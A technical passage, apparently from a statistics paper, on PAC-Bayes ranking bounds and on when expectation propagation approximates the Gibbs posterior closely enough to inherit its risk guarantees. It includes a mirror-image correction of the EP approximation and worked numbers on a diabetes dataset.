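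Most theory still concerns the exact Gibbs posterior, including the 2026 bounds of Wang and Yang. A year after the ranking paper, three of the same four researchers turned to variational inference and proved that its approximation keeps the rate.

The same later work gives a guarantee that would have covered EP, because Alquier and colleagues prove a ranking bound that holds for every distribution over weights at once. The argument with n/2 separate pairs also works for the binary-kl form. If the training AUC on the diabetes data is 0.86 and q is 10 nats from a prior fixed in advance, the training error over all pairs is 0.063. With δ = 0.05, the risk is then at most 0.184, compared with 0.224 for random ranking, which corresponds to an AUC of at least about 0.59. This guarantee is valid but weak, because 532 people give only 266 separate pairs.

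### An oracle bound with one condition

The theorems would apply to EP if its reverse KL to the Gibbs posterior G were small enough. The oracle bound derived earlier for an arbitrary q contains the term KL(q‖G)/λ. If we can prove that KL(q‖G) is at most K nats for EP with probability at least 1 − η, then K/λ can replace that term, and the bound holds for EP with probability at least 1 − δ − η.

For ranking without a margin condition, the extra term is also K/λ. With the margin condition, it is at most 2K/λ because the last step of the proof multiplies by at most 2.

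The ranking theorems show that, in both cases with a Gaussian prior, K can be of order d log n without changing the rate. Ignoring constants, this is 44 nats for the diabetes data, which has seven weights and 532 people. A Gaussian with the right covariance would have a KL divergence of about 44 nats if its mean were off by 3.5 standard deviations in every weight. EP's risk can therefore converge at the same rate as the Gibbs posterior's even if EP is quite inaccurate, but nobody has proved that K stays of order d log n for EP.

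### Correcting q after EP has finished

One way to reduce KL(q‖G) is to adjust q after running EP. Ng and colleagues do this for skewed posteriors, following a construction by Pozza and colleagues. To draw from the corrected distribution, draw θ from EP's Gaussian and find its mirror image θ′ = 2m − θ on the other side of the mean. Keep θ with probability

a(θ) = G(θ)/(G(θ) + G(θ′)),

and otherwise use θ′. The unknown Z cancels from this ratio. The corrected density is 2q(θ)a(θ), so it has a formula too.

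This correction never increases the reverse KL. Grouping the weight vectors into mirror-image pairs splits KL(q‖G) into two terms, one for how q spreads its probability over the pairs and one for how it divides the probability within each pair. The correction leaves the first term unchanged and makes the second zero, because it divides the probability within each pair exactly as G does. The linear bound at the same λ therefore cannot increase either.

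In the one-weight classifier from the previous section, the Gibbs posterior G keeps the prior's full density for positive weights and a quarter of it for negative ones. A Gaussian equal to the prior has a reverse KL of 0.22 nats, which the correction reduces to zero. The correction does nothing for a wide Gaussian halfway between two equal peaks, because the Gaussian and G are both already symmetric. The certificate also takes more work to evaluate, since the analyst has to estimate the training error and the KL divergence from π by sampling.

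### Where the condition is plausible

The guarantee is strongest for a smooth loss with a minimum curvature. With one unknown, the calculation in the previous section bounds KL(q‖G) by a small fraction of a nat. This bound holds at every fixed point of EP, so it doesn't depend on where EP starts.

Logistic and probit regression with many more examples than weights are the next most plausible cases. When the posterior is nearly Gaussian, EP's leading error in the variance comes from skewness. Skewness along each direction adds roughly its square divided by 12 to the KL divergence. A skewness of 0.5 in each of 25 independent directions would add about 0.5 nats, while 25 log n is 230 nats for n = 10,000 examples.

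A proof for these models needs a tighter bound on the variance than the Brascamp–Lieb inequality gives. Dehaene and Barthelmé call for extending the inequality to distributions that are sharply curved near the peak and much flatter in the tails. The proof would also have to cover several weights at once, since their theorem covers only one.

Bounded losses offer another route when λ is much smaller than n, because each site exp(−(λ/n)ℓᵢ(θ)) is then almost flat. With ε = λ/n, the logarithm of the site's average under the cavity is −ε times the average loss, plus a term of order ε². EP computes each replacement from the derivatives of this logarithm with respect to the cavity's mean. If we drop the ε² terms, adding up the replacements gives exactly the equations that VI solves to find a stationary point of J over Gaussians.

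The total error from the dropped terms, relative to the width of q, is of order nε² = λ²/n. At λ = √n this stays constant as n grows, and would typically mean a loss of about a constant number of nats. The error is even smaller for ranking, at λ²/(n₊n₋), because the number of sites grows like n². With λ = 150 on the diabetes data, the dropped terms would change q's precision by only about 6 per cent even if every pair were on the boundary under the cavity. This could explain why EP works well on a loss that violates all the smoothness assumptions in its theory.

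But a stationary point of J is not always a minimum, so for the 0-1 loss this argument would at best show that EP does about as well as a VI algorithm that may get stuck. The hinge loss avoids this problem because its J is convex and its sites are log-concave. A full proof would have to bound the constants, show that J is nearly minimal wherever its stationarity equations nearly hold, and show that EP reaches a fixed point.

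The condition is doubtful when the posterior has several separate peaks, as in mixture models. The results of Hjort and Titterington don't apply here, because they assume the estimate converges to one true value. If q covers two distant peaks, as in the previous section's example, the extra term in the oracle bound does not shrink with more data. The certificate is still valid, and it would include the high training error of the weights between the peaks.
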